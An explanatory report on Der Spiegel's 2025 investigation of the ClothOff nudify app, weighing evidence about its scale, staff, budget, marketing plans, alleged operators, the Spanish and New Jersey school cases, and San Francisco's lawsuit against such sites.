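# Der Spiegel's 2025 reporting on leaked internal material from the ClothOff nudify app

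## What ClothOff is and how Der Spiegel came to report on it

In June and July 2025, the German news magazine Der Spiegel published an investigation of ClothOff, a website that uses artificial intelligence to make fake nude pictures of real people. The reporters drew on an anonymous former ClothOff employee (the whistleblower) and on internal company communications and campaign documents that Der Spiegel says it holds. The investigation covers the people behind the site and the business's staff, finances, marketing and purchase of other services.

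Products like ClothOff are usually called nudify apps. The term covers any website, phone app or chat bot that uses AI to turn an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. The advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch prefers "non-consensual sexualisation tools", partly because some of them stop at underwear or swimwear, and partly because they work the same way whether or not the person in the photo has agreed. If the person has not agreed, the result is non-consensual intimate imagery, which means real or fabricated sexual images that someone makes or shares without the consent of the person shown.

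### The service from the user's side

CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says* describes how the American television programme 60 Minutes went through the site in late 2024 with Kolina Koltai, a senior researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat. Visitors click to accept that they must be 18 and may not use photos of other people without permission or of anyone under 18. Nobody checks whether they comply, and explicit pictures appear straight after the click. A visitor uploads a photo and gets back a picture of the same person naked. The first picture is free, and after that visitors buy credits, priced from $2 to $40. Another feature puts the person in the photo into a choice of sexual poses.

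CBS News' *AI was used to turn a teen's photo into a nude image* describes ClothOff's results as very real-looking and reports that the app also accepts photos of men, though users want female nudes far more often.

The operators state on the site that "processing of minors is impossible". 60 Minutes emailed to ask for evidence and got no answer. Koltai had seen people post AI nudes on social media of girls who were clearly in high school. When she searched for the original photos, she found pictures from a school swim meet, among others. CBS News does not link those images to ClothOff, but a Spanish court had already linked the service to fake nudes of girls as young as eleven.

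Many online payment companies forbid the use of their services for nudified images, yet 60 Minutes found PayPal, credit cards and Google Pay all on offer. According to Koltai, ClothOff and similar sites send the customer's payment through websites that pretend to sell flowers or photography lessons. PayPal told the programme that it had banned ClothOff a year earlier and that it closes the accounts of these redirect sites when it finds them, after which ClothOff often opens new ones. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) had earlier traced ClothOff tokens to a seller's account on G2A, a marketplace for video games. Koltai contrasted the people behind the large sites with "some guy in a basement" and thought they had built complex networks before.

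ClothOff and its competitors get much of their advertising for free by encouraging customers to promote them. Users show off their favourite before-and-after pairs on social media, so a picture of someone may reach strangers as well as the user who paid for it.

### Almendralejo and Westfield

Fake nudes existed before 2023, but according to the online publication Indicator, general-purpose AI models that year removed the need for technical skill or a lot of footage of the victim. One photo and an internet connection were enough, and teenagers have easy access to both. Two school cases that year made ClothOff widely known.

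In August or September 2023, a group of boys in Almendralejo, a town of about 34,000 people in Extremadura, south-western Spain, made fake nudes of twenty local girls aged eleven to fifteen. The facts are unusually well established because the juvenile court in Badajoz set them out in a judgment of 20 June 2024. The legal scholar Sánchez Benítez (2025) quotes and discusses the judgment in *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?*. The boys had followed links on Telegram to at least two tools, ClothOff and a bot. They took real photos from the girls' social media profiles, combined the faces with naked bodies that were not the girls' own, and shared the results in two WhatsApp groups. According to press reports at the time, one of the girls swore to her parents that she had not done anything.

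The court held fifteen boys responsible for twenty offences of degrading treatment and twenty of distributing child pornography. Spanish law counts a realistic image of a minor as child pornography even if the body is fake. It was an agreed judgment, which the defence accepts instead of contesting the case at trial. The judge gave the boys a year of supervised freedom, with instruction in sex and relationships, responsible use of technology, and gender equality. They also had to pay costs, and their phones were wiped before being returned. English-language accounts sometimes call this a suspended sentence, which is not quite accurate. The judgment does not mention compensation for the girls, which surprised Sánchez Benítez, who did not know whether the families had waived it or meant to claim it elsewhere.

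One of the fifteen later received a second penalty when the Spanish Data Protection Agency fined him €2,000 for spreading the images. The agency reasoned that a person's face is personal data and that he had no lawful ground for processing it. It reduced the fine to €1,200 because he admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily. The press reports collected in the OECD's AI incident monitor entry *Spain Fines Minors for AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adolescents* (2025) describe it as the first fine of its kind in Europe, and according to several of them, his parents paid it. Sánchez Benítez wonders whether it punishes the boy twice for the same act. The court and the agency penalised only the boys who had used the tool, not the people who sold it to them.

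The other case came to light a few weeks later at Westfield High School in New Jersey, where the number of victims is less certain. Yané (2023) reported in *Officials*, for the local broadcaster News 12, that seven girls had been positively identified. One of them, Francesca Mani, thought the boys might have used the faces of more than thirty. The boys had shared the images among themselves over the summer, and the girls found out on 20 October 2023. Mani, who was 14, had assumed that people who did this were "creeps online", but it turned out to be a classmate.

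*Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) describes the victims as tenth-grade girls, who in the United States are usually 15 or 16, though some, like Mani, were a little younger. The school district said that it had immediately opened an investigation, consulted the police and provided group counselling. Mani objected to how the school handled the case. She told CBS News that it called the girls to the principal's office by name over the loudspeaker but took the boys out of class privately. According to Mani and her mother, the school suspended one student, who then returned. Her mother went to the police, but more than a year later no charges had been filed.

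A court's findings link ClothOff to the Almendralejo case. The evidence for Westfield is decent but slightly weaker. A lawsuit by another of the victims there alleges that a boy uploaded Instagram photos to ClothOff and that at least one of the fakes circulated on Snapchat. A Guardian investigation from February 2024 also put the app at the centre of both cases. The two cases are easy to confuse. For example, the complaint in a later New Jersey suit against ClothOff's operators gives the Spanish victims as 21 girls aged 11 to 17, according to New Jersey 101.5. The Badajoz judgment, which gives twenty girls and an upper age of fifteen, is the better source.

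Other schools had similar cases. While officials in New Jersey were dealing with Westfield, others were investigating a teenage boy at a high school near Seattle over similar images of fellow students, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023). 60 Minutes found nearly thirty such cases in American schools over twenty months. Der Spiegel, as quoted by AlgorithmWatch, reported that more than 500 South Korean schools and universities were affected in 2024. Most of these cases have no known connection to ClothOff. The app drew attention because it was named in two of the earliest and best-publicised cases, on two continents, within about two months.

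### The reported scale

According to summaries of Der Spiegel's 2025 article, it reported that ClothOff had 27 million visitors in the first half of 2024 and produced 200,000 images a day. That is about 148,000 visitors a day and roughly 1.35 images per visitor, including those who only looked at the demonstration. The ratio could be right, because the first picture is free and a regular customer may make dozens. Some images may also be made without a visit to the website, since a lawsuit against the operators alleges that other sites and apps can connect to ClothOff's generator. Still, the ratio is somewhat high, and the image count looks less reliable than the visitor count.

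An outside firm can estimate a website's traffic, but it can't see how many images the servers produce. A daily image count therefore almost has to come from the operators or someone who worked for them, and operators have an obvious reason to overstate it.

Der Spiegel's total works out at 4.5 million visitors a month to ClothOff in the first half of 2024. CBS News reported that Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, counted more than 3 million visits in a single month in late 2024. Visits should outnumber visitors, since one person can visit many times, but here the figure for visits is lower. Traffic may have fallen during the year, Graphika may have counted one web address and Der Spiegel's source several, or "visitors" may have been a loose word for visits. The figures differ by well under a factor of two, and on either one the site drew millions of visits a month.

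### The order of publication

Others had investigated ClothOff before Der Spiegel. Two investigations in February 2024 tried to identify its operators, who had taken some trouble to stay anonymous. Bellingcat found that the man presented as ClothOff's chief executive was an AI-generated image. The Guardian, after a six-month investigation for its podcast series *Black Box*, named several people who had worked for ClothOff or seemed to have links to it, following a trail that led to Belarus and Russia. It also described operators who distorted their voices when answering questions from the media. Later that year, 60 Minutes visited the Buenos Aires address listed on the site and found the office of a YouTube channel about politics, where the employee who opened the door had never heard of ClothOff.

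Der Spiegel published its first story on ClothOff in December 2024, the same month CBS published its 60 Minutes material. Its story based on the whistleblower's information was out in German by 12 June 2025. The English version, "Using AI to Humiliate Women", is dated 1 July 2025 and is by Max Hoppenstedt, Marvin Milatz and a third reporter, Heinrichs. Because of the gap between the two versions, some accounts date the same revelations to June and others to July.

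The reporting combines several kinds of evidence with different strengths. The whistleblower's testimony can explain how people inside the operation divided the work and what they were trying to achieve, but it comes from one anonymous person whose motives readers cannot examine. Internal material can show what the operation planned and what its people told each other at a given date, though what they did later may differ. A ClothOff database that was openly accessible on the internet pointed to four people behind the service. It can link names to ClothOff without relying on anyone's word, but it doesn't establish what each person did. The company's replies can show which claims it is prepared to dispute in public, but its denials are weak evidence without corroboration, because the people behind it invented their own chief executive.

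## What the insider and the internal documents say about the business

The description of the company's daily operations appears to come mainly from the whistleblower's testimony, while the marketing plan comes from the campaign documents. This difference in sources matters most for claims about money. Anyone who worked at ClothOff would know roughly how many colleagues they had and whether managers set deadlines, but in most companies only a few people see the accounts, so a programmer or social media manager might know the budget only from hearsay.

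A former employee may also have a grudge or want to play down their own part. Those motives give them little reason to invent a headcount, but could bias their account of who was responsible for what.

### Staff and budget

According to summaries of Der Spiegel's article, ClothOff has an annual budget of about €3 million and more than 30 people working for it, including programmers and social media teams with fixed plans and deadlines. This fits Koltai's view that a site of this size is not the work of one man in a basement.

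ClothOff's €3 million budget is what it planned to spend in a year. The summaries give no revenue figure, so the budget doesn't show how much the company earned. A company with the same budget might take in €10 million and make a large profit, or take in €1 million and rely on investors' money.

The staffing and budget figures are at least consistent. A budget of €3 million for 30 people comes to €100,000 each. The planned advertising in four European countries, described below, would take €600,000 of the budget and leave €80,000 per person, which would also have to cover computing, payment fees and the purchase of other services. Those amounts are ordinary for a small software company. However, if both figures came from the same person, they could be consistent and still be wrong.

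Customers could plausibly cover a budget of this size. At mid-2025 exchange rates, €3 million was about $3.5 million. CBS News found credits on sale for $2 to $40. If a typical purchase were $20, ClothOff would need about 15,000 purchases a month, or one for every 300 of the 4.5 million monthly visitors that Der Spiegel reported. At $5, it would need one for roughly every 75 visitors. Nobody outside the company knows the typical purchase, but either rate is believable for a site that gives away the first picture and charges for the next.

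### ClothOff's share of the trade

*AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a July 2025 investigation by the investigative researcher Santiago Lakatos and Indicator, estimated that nudify websites earn up to $36 million a year. Lakatos and Indicator believed this was the first estimate of the sites' overall turnover. They manually reviewed the business models, infrastructure and marketing of 85 sites and took further data from several third-party platforms. Outsiders can see a site's prices and estimate its visits, but they have to make assumptions about how many visitors pay and how much they spend. The $36 million is therefore the top of an estimated range, and it excludes businesses that work only through phone apps or chatbots.

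ClothOff's reported budget is about a tenth of that $36 million. If its revenue at least covered its budget, it took in about a tenth or more of the trade's income, and a larger share if the true total is well below that figure. That seems about right for one of the best-known of the 85 services.

The revenue estimate is harder to reconcile with the reported 200,000 images a day, or 73 million a year. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a six-month study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that researches online extremism and abuse, found prices as low as $1 per image. Even at that price, 73 million paid images would bring in $73 million, twice the upper estimate for all the websites together. If ClothOff earned just enough to cover its budget, customers paid for fewer than one image in twenty. Each visitor gets only one free sample, so free samples could hardly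 account for the rest, which is another reason to doubt the daily count.

In October 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reported a much larger revenue figure. The group, which investigates large technology companies, created test accounts for a 13-year-old boy and found that they could reach 135 nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. Those apps had made $3.9 billion, more than a hundred times Lakatos's annual figure. But the $3.9 billion is their total revenue to date, and they are phone apps, whereas Lakatos studied websites. The apps also had 5.5 billion downloads, an average of about 41 million each, which suggests that many are popular photo or video editors that can also undress people, and that most of their income comes from other uses. The figure therefore gives little reason to revise the estimate for the websites.

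A nudify website needs little infrastructure of its own. Lakatos examined the source code of 85 such sites and concluded that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. Some took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. An operator who can rent or borrow these services can spend more on staff, advertising and acquisitions, which is where ClothOff concentrates its effort, according to Der Spiegel.

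### The purchase of other nudify apps

Der Spiegel reported that ClothOff had bought a network of nudify apps and owned at least ten. Their monthly views reportedly ranged from hundreds of thousands to several million. The largest would be about as big as ClothOff's own website was in late 2024. If the claim is true, ClothOff's own traffic is a poor measure of how many people its owners reach, and ClothOff owns some of its apparent competitors.

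The traffic figures are easier to check than the ownership claim, because anyone can look up an estimate of a website's visits. Proving that ClothOff bought a site would take something like a sale contract, a payment record or an internal message about the deal. The summaries repeat the claim without describing any such evidence. The claim probably comes from the whistleblower, the internal material or both.

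The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 181 nudify websites and found that a smaller number of connected groups often run them, with shared hosting, branding and legal arrangements, so it would not be unusual for one company to own ten or more. However, the lawsuit alleges that other sites can connect to ClothOff's generator, so at least some of the sites that appear linked to ClothOff may be customers with different owners. An employee who saw a list of connected services could mistake customers' sites for ones ClothOff owned, although the reported claim is specifically about a purchase.

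Operators with ten brands can also send customers to a site that still works when the authorities or a payment company act against another. Bringing the services under one owner would make this possible, whether or not that was the reason for buying them.

### The marketing plan

The marketing plan has the strongest support in the documents. According to summaries, the campaign documents cover advertising on Telegram, Reddit and the anonymous message board 4chan, as well as a campaign using fake nudes of celebrities. The planners targeted men aged 16 to 35, whom they also described by their interests, and budgeted €150,000 each for Germany, France, Spain and Britain.

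The amounts for the four countries total €600,000, equal to a fifth of the reported annual budget of €3 million, though the money may not have been due in a single year or come out of that budget. ClothOff was reportedly considering other countries too, so the €600,000 may not cover all of its planned expansion.

Two details of the plan conflict with the rules on ClothOff's own website. Visitors must confirm that they are at least 18, but the plan's target group starts at 16. A company worried about under-age customers would be unlikely to write 16 into a campaign document, particularly for Spain, where boys had used the app on their schoolmates, though someone may have carelessly copied a standard marketing category. The site also tells customers not to use photos of other people without permission. A campaign with fake nudes of celebrities would break that rule unless the celebrities agreed,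 and the operators could not blame a customer because they or their contractors would be making the pictures.

These were plans, and there is no public evidence that the celebrity campaign ran or that ClothOff spent the four national budgets.

There is also evidence of other promotion, some of it from before Der Spiegel's article. The boys in Almendralejo found ClothOff through Telegram links in 2023, though it is unclear who posted them. The technology news site 404 Media reported that one of Pornhub's most popular performers was promoting the app by May 2024. A lawsuit against the operators alleges that Telegram bots showed images made with ClothOff to hundreds of thousands of people. The planned promotion on Telegram would therefore have continued something that was already happening. The best evidence of promotion on Reddit and 4chan concerns nudify apps in general.

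### Promotion on Reddit and 4chan

In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied both sites from 9 June to 21 November 2025, so their data begin in the same week as Der Spiegel's German article. They collected 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI content and searched them for the names of 54 commercial nudify apps. They do not name the apps, to avoid advertising them. Their results can show whether a plan like ClothOff's makes sense, but not whether ClothOff carried it out.

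On Reddit, 3,683 of the posts and comments mentioned one of the apps, and only one of these also mentioned consent. Two thirds of the 1,543 users who wrote them also posted a referral link, which earns the user a reward when a newcomer follows it or buys something. One app offered two free credits whenever a friend bought credits. The researchers compare the system to multi-level marketing, in which customers recruit other customers. Some users traded clicks on each other's links. In one discussion, more than 380 replies contained referral links, and some people posted up to ten in quick succession, so the researchers suspected that bots posted some of them.

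Hardly any of these promoters posted regularly. They posted a referral link 2.4 times on average, and even the ten most active did so on fewer than 15 of the 165 days. The ten most prolific posters averaged just 0.06 replies per submission, while the users who attracted the most replies posted only about three times each. Promoters often attached their links to other people's popular posts.

This looks much like CBS News's description of ClothOff, whose customers advertise it by showing off their results. It also means a nudify app's budget in euros is a poor guide to how much advertising it gets on Reddit, because the company can pay promoters in credits that cost it very little. Some promotion may involve actual payment. Medeiros and colleagues found 419 users who posted links to more than one app, and thought they either used several apps themselves or worked for several companies.

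The rewards seem to matter a great deal. The most-mentioned app in the study lost its lead in October 2025, when the company behind it changed its terms to allow it to end its rewards programme and take credits away from users. Mentions fell sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints about missing credits. This is one app and the timing could be a coincidence, but it suggests that many users were promoting it for the credits rather than out of enthusiasm.

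ClothOff would have been less welcome on 4chan. The researchers analysed 282,154 comments from a long-running series of discussions about fake sexual images, and only 284, or about one in a thousand, mentioned a commercial nudify product. The regulars prefer free tools they can run on their own computers. When someone posted a link to a paid product, 30% of the reactions were negative, whereas about 90% of reactions to a popular type of free add-on were positive.

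The evidence is too weak to call the board hostile to paid services, since 30% is still a minority and the number of links was small. Users also asked others to make an image for them 17,702 times, and the researchers counted responses to only 62 of those requests. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that some of the disappointed users may turn to commercial apps. An advertiser could do reasonably well among them even if the regulars sneer at the product.

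4chan's users don't object to making money from such images either. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), another study of the site, identifies 61 active providers of fake nudes who want both recognition and money. They encourage requests and train new providers. They might dislike a company such as ClothOff mainly because it competes with them.

Few comments mentioned paid products, so ClothOff probably wasn't running a large campaign inside those discussions in the second half of 2025. This is weaker evidence about the rest of 4chan, because the researchers covered a single series of discussions on one board. They also analysed the text of comments, so banner advertisements would not have shown up in their data.

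### Where visitors come from

Forum posts show that promotion takes place, but not how many people it brings in. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 52.4% of visits to the ten most popular nudify websites were direct, meaning that people typed the address, used a bookmark, or had a browser that didn't pass on where they came from. Search engines supplied 25% of visits, links on other websites 16.1%, social media 3.6%, and display advertising 2.7%. On those figures, the kinds of promotion in ClothOff's plan would produce only a small part of a large site's traffic.

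The institute counted more than 5.7 million visits from mainstream social media to a wider set of nudify sites and apps. Of these, 1.82 million came from YouTube, 1.3 million from X, 691,000 from Reddit and 464,000 from Facebook. Reddit's share was about 12%, so it was a sensible place to advertise but not the obvious first choice. The reported plan does not include YouTube or X, the two largest sources.

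Facebook and Instagram do not either, though other nudify services were advertising heavily there at the time. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that over 600 identical advertisements for nudify tools ran on the two platforms between April and July 2025, aimed at British users. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that more than 25,000 nudify advertisements were found on Meta's platforms during 2025. Meta had promised to act against such advertisements, so ClothOff's planners may have preferred places with looser moderation. The documents Der Spiegel obtained may also cover only part of the company's advertising.

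The traffic shares probably understate the effect of promotion. Visits from messaging apps often register as direct, so far more people could be coming from Telegram than the social media figure implies. Someone may also see a before-and-after picture on Reddit and search for the app's name a week later, and that visit would be counted as search traffic.

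## Who runs the service, and how the claims were checked

Der Spiegel's most useful evidence about the people behind ClothOff is a database that the company left open on the internet. According to summaries of the magazine's reporting, the database pointed to four people from Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. None of them answered Der Spiegel's questions.

Databases are usually exposed by accident, when someone forgets to require a password and anyone who finds the server's address can read the records. How closely a database ties a named person to the business depends on the kind of record the name appears in. An administrator's login or a payment to a personal bank account would be a close tie, while an email address in an old test record might belong to a freelancer who worked there for a week. Even an administrator isn't necessarily an owner, since full access is something technicians need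 and owners often don't.

The database has one clear advantage over the whistleblower's testimony, since nobody wrote it for a journalist to read. ClothOff's operators have planted false information elsewhere, so the database could be a decoy. But they put their invented chief executive in a published interview, where people would see him, and an unsecured server would be an odd place to plant false evidence.

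### The Russian-language evidence

Der Spiegel had other reasons to place the operation in the former Soviet Union. The internal communications were entirely in Russian, the company used an email service based in Russia, and the whistleblower said all the staff worked in former Soviet countries.

The use of Russian is good evidence that nearly all the staff speak it. In a team of more than 30, some of the conversation would probably have been in English if even a few colleagues didn't speak Russian. It is much weaker evidence of where they are, because millions of people in Belarus, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and the Baltic states speak Russian every day, as do large emigrant communities further west.

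The email service adds little to this. Russian speakers often use Russian email providers wherever they live, and an operator in another country might choose one hoping it would ignore requests from European police.

Only the whistleblower's statement is directly about where ClothOff's staff work. A former employee would probably know this, though perhaps not for every colleague. In conversations The Guardian saw, staff used only first names, and people who hide their surnames may also be vague about their location.

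These pieces of evidence agree, but they may not be independent. If the whistleblower supplied the internal communications, Der Spiegel got both the documents and the testimony from the same person. The documents would still add some support, since forging a large body of routine office messages is much harder than telling a false story.

The whistleblower also came forward after Der Spiegel's December 2024 story, and well after two other outlets had published names and countries. Someone pretending to be an insider could have repeated the published links to Belarus and Russia. Unpublished details are better evidence of inside knowledge, provided that reporters could confirm them. The budget, the acquisitions and the marketing plan were all new in 2025, but only the marketing plan is clearly supported by documents.

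Der Spiegel does not appear to have published the internal material or the database. It may have had good reason not to, since the messages could identify the whistleblower and the database could contain information about customers or victims. But outsiders can't check the material for forgery or read the messages in context, so they have to rely on the magazine's own checks and on what other investigations found by different means.

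### The Guardian's trail to Minsk

The Guardian published its findings on 29 February 2024. The names below are allegations by news organisations and not findings by a court.

The paper's reporters saw screenshots of a Telegram account in the name of Dasha Babicheva, apparently a woman in her mid-twenties in Minsk, Belarus. The account's user discussed bank applications, changes to the website and business partnerships on ClothOff's behalf, and told another firm which email address to give to journalists. An Instagram account with the same name and phone number, and some of the same pictures, went private after the reporters started asking questions. Babicheva did not respond to them.

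The evidence about Alaiksandr Babichau, whom social media accounts identify as her brother, is less direct. A ClothOff job advertisement told applicants to write to an address at the website AI-Imagecraft, whose owner had hidden their name. An almost identical website, A-Imagecraft, openly listed Babichau as its owner. The reporters could log in to both with the same username and password. The shared login is better evidence than the similar design, which anyone could copy, because unconnected sites would not normally accept each other's logins.

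ClothOff staff also referred to someone called "Al" on Telegram as the founder. Al and an account in Babichau's name both posted footage of the same hotel in Macau on 24 January 2024, and posted from rooms in the same Hong Kong hotel two days later. The Guardian acknowledged that they could be two people who travelled at the same time. Still, the matching hotels and dates are hard to explain as coincidence.

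Babichau denied by phone any connection to the app. He also said he had no sister called Dasha and that a Telegram account with his name and phone number was not his. Shortly after the call, that account blocked the newspaper.

The main link to Russia was GGSel, an online marketplace for video games that its chief executive described as a way for Russian gamers to get round Western sanctions. ClothOff and GGSel had both briefly listed the same London company, GG Technology Ltd, on their websites in 2023. A LinkedIn profile in Babichau's name listed GGSel as his employer, as did the profile of a web developer whose account on the code-sharing site GitHub had briefly contained ClothOff's source code. A man who answered the developer's listed number said he was not a web developer and had nothing to do with ClothOff.

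GGSel denied any involvement with ClothOff and said that neither man had ever worked there. It also denied any connection to GG Technology, but did not explain why its website had named that company as its owner.

The reporters made less progress by tracing payments to ClothOff, which led to Texture Oasis, a London-registered company that claimed to sell products for architectural and industrial design. The company had copied its website text and a list of staff from a legitimate business, and one of the supposed employees had never heard of Texture Oasis. It looks like a shell company for disguising payments, which shows that the operators were hiding but doesn't identify them.

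### Bellingcat's trail through websites and payments

Bellingcat had published its own investigation six days earlier. It started from four services, ClothOff, Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes, and looked at who had registered their many web addresses, where the sites were hosted and who received the customers' money.

The sites had very similar layouts. Some Undress addresses redirected visitors to ClothOff, and one Nudify site carried an Undress banner. The investigators also found a dedicated server with 35 web addresses that included names such as ClothOff and Undress. Shared hosting can put thousands of unrelated websites on one machine, but a dedicated server normally has one customer, so the sites on it are probably connected.

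The payment evidence is stronger. ClothOff and DrawNudes sent customers paying in cryptocurrency to the same Coinbase account, named "ClothOffAI". Competitors might buy the same website template or rent the same image generator, but they would rarely let a rival collect their income. A payment agent who worked for both could also explain the shared account, though an agent would have less reason to name it after one client.

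For other kinds of payment, the services relied on salespeople they called dealers, who were available in chats around the clock. A dealer might give the buyer a link to an individual's PayPal account or to a website that looked like a computer repair business. Customers could also pay ClothOff in "skins", decorative video game items that players trade. On a gaming marketplace called IGV, one seller's account made about 200 sales of image credits in a week.

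The G2A seller account that took payments for ClothOff tokens listed a Delaware company, Aurora Borealis, as its contact. The company's chief executive is Vitalii Ionov, a Russian who lives in Valencia, Spain. A second G2A account sold some of the same game keys under identical product titles and listed a New Zealand company in which Ionov held 96 of the 100 shares. On LinkedIn, he described himself as a board member of GGSel. Neither Ionov nor his companies replied to Bellingcat.

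These records connect Ionov's companies to accounts that sold, or may have sold, ClothOff's tokens. They don't show that he ran ClothOff, and Bellingcat suggested only that he "may be behind the network". G2A attributed such sales to "third-party agents", and a reseller may have handled the tokens for a commission.

The company names on the websites are even less reliable. ClothOff's main site listed BS Europe OÜ, an Estonian company owned by Serhii Cheromush, a businessman originally from Ukraine. He did not reply before publication, but in February 2025 he told Bellingcat that the site was using the name without permission. He said his company had never owned the sites or accepted money from their users, and he called the operators "scammers". He also said he had helped the Guardian's reporters identify the people who started the services.

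His denial is plausible. ClothOff later listed a different company, Grupo Digital, at a Buenos Aires address where CBS News found an unconnected YouTube channel. The operators may have used a stranger's company in the same way. It is also unclear whether GG Technology and Itai Tech, two British companies named on the network's sites, were involved. Company records listed their owners as a Ukrainian man and a woman from Latvia, neither of whom replied.

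### Where the investigations agree

All three investigations led mainly to people from former Soviet countries, and Spanish prosecutors also suspected that ClothOff's developers were somewhere in eastern Europe. Der Spiegel relied on an exposed database and an insider, The Guardian on screenshots and logins, and Bellingcat on servers and payment accounts. Such different kinds of evidence are unlikely to all be misleading in the same direction.

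The agreement on particular companies is weaker evidence. Both 2024 investigations mention GGSel and GG Technology, but both drew the connection partly from what the websites displayed, so a false company name posted there by the operators would have misled both teams.

The Guardian and Bellingcat differ more on the individuals. The Guardian identified people who seemed to do ClothOff's daily work, at least two of them apparently from Minsk. Bellingcat mostly found the owners of companies and payment accounts, who were in Spain, the United States, Ukraine and Thailand. These findings are compatible, because a business that uses shell companies often has one group of people doing the work and another named on the paperwork. Ionov's home in Valencia also doesn't contradict the whistleblower's claim about where the staff work, since someone who handles payments through his own company need not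 be an employee.

The four people in Der Spiegel's report come from the same part of the world as most of these people, but they may not be the same individuals. A later lawsuit doesn't settle the matter either. According to Indicator, the complaint says that Babichau and Babicheva developed, maintain and oversee ClothOff, but the Guardian had already published both names, so the plaintiff's lawyers may have started from its article. The complaint also names a company that neither of the 2024 investigations mentioned, AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., which is registered in the British Virgin Islands and which New Jersey 101.5 describes as the site's owner.

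In February 2024, The Guardian put ClothOff's traffic at more than 4 million visits a month. This is close to the 4.5 million monthly visitors implied by Der Spiegel's total for the first half of that year. The Guardian's figure supports the magazine's visitor count but doesn't help identify the operators.

### Do the older links support the claim of acquisitions?

Bellingcat's findings make it easier to believe that ClothOff's owners control several nudify apps. They don't show that ClothOff bought those apps, and in some ways they suggest a different history.

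The older websites look more like one group launching several brands than like established competitors that ClothOff later bought. Competitors with separate origins would probably have had different designs, servers and owners. Bellingcat found similar designs across all four services, and many of the web addresses dated from around the same time. Most of the addresses on the dedicated server first appeared there on the same two dates in 2023, the year ClothOff launched. Older copies of at least three ClothOff sites named Itai Tech, the company otherwise listed on Undress and Nudify, and called the service Undress.

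The purchases may have come later and involved other apps. Der Spiegel reported at least ten services, and Bellingcat's 2024 investigation covered the history of four, so at least six are unaccounted for.

Bellingcat was unsure how closely the four services were connected. It called them a "loosely affiliated network" but also wrote that the shared servers were a clue that "the same entity" was behind them. Only the second description would fit Der Spiegel's account of a single owner, because a loose network could be separate partners who share servers and payment accounts.

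### The company's answers

ClothOff dealt with Der Spiegel through a spokesman who called himself "Elias". The name does not identify him or show whether he has any authority to speak for the owners.

A blog about AI published what it called exclusive interviews with ClothOff's invented chief executive and with the founder of Undress. The blog's owner told Bellingcat that the two companies had supplied the portraits and that his staff had conducted the interviews by email, without meeting the subjects. He had assumed both companies were credible because their websites claimed coverage by the BBC, Forbes and other outlets. That coverage does not appear to have existed. He conceded that one portrait looked AI-generated, and he took the ClothOff interview down.

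In February 2024, the company told The Guardian that it had no connection with GGSel or with anyone the paper named. A spokesperson repeated the website's claim about minors, but did not explain how the app kept their pictures out or where the images in Spain had come from. The Badajoz judgment, which named ClothOff, came four months later. The spokesperson also suggested that the Westfield pictures might have come from a competitor.

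ClothOff's denials about particular people could still be true. Even a dishonest company may be right that a newspaper named the wrong person, and Cheromush's complaint shows how such a mistake might happen. But ClothOff could have made its denials much more convincing by showing who does own it.

The silence of the four people in Der Spiegel's report is harder to interpret. People who ran the service would have an obvious reason not to answer, but so might a former contractor who feared prosecution, or someone unconnected to ClothOff who thought the magazine's message was a scam.

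## What outside measurements and official action have shown since

### Traffic after publication

According to Indicator, ClothOff's main web address had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, about four months after Der Spiegel's German article. That was more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025, so if the article deterred users, the effect didn't last.

The doubling probably overstates ClothOff's growth, because the earlier average is oddly low. It was less than a million visits a month, while Graphika had counted more than 3 million in a single month in late 2024. One likely reason is that ClothOff's known websites went offline at some point before March 2025, when San Francisco's lawyers reported it to a court. Traffic would have dropped while the sites were down, and a replacement address would have started with almost no visitors, so part of the later rise may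 be a recovery of lost traffic.

The October figure is also risky to compare with the 27 million visitors, or 4.5 million a month, that Der Spiegel reported for the first half of 2024, because Indicator counted visits rather than visitors, and only at one web address.

The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) suggests that these differences are smaller than they look. According to the complaint, an unidentified operator called "Doe #5" runs a website that had about 26.9 million visits in the same six months. The site's name is blacked out in the public version, but the city later described ClothOff in the same words, including the advertising slogan, the "VIP coins" and the list of payment methods, so the site is almost certainly ClothOff. Der Spiegel's figure of 27 million "visitors" therefore probably counts visits, and probably covers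 only one website.

If so, traffic to ClothOff's main site fell by more than half between early 2024 and October 2025. The business as a whole may not have shrunk, since its owners could have moved customers to other web addresses or to the other nudify apps they reportedly bought.

Ten of the top nudify websites together received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, only 4% more than six months earlier. With the total so steady, ClothOff was probably winning customers back or taking them from competitors.

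### San Francisco's lawsuit

The first major legal action against ClothOff came before Der Spiegel published anything about it. In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's City Attorney, sued the owners of 16 heavily visited nudify websites. His office's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024) puts their combined traffic at over 200 million visits in six months, of which ClothOff's share would be about 13%. Chiu asked the court to order the sites removed, bar the owners from running similar ones and impose civil penalties.

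The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets a city attorney sue a business for practices that break other laws, in this case state and federal bans on distributing non-consensual intimate imagery. No victim has to prove which website made her picture. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*) that proving this is almost impossible for most victims.

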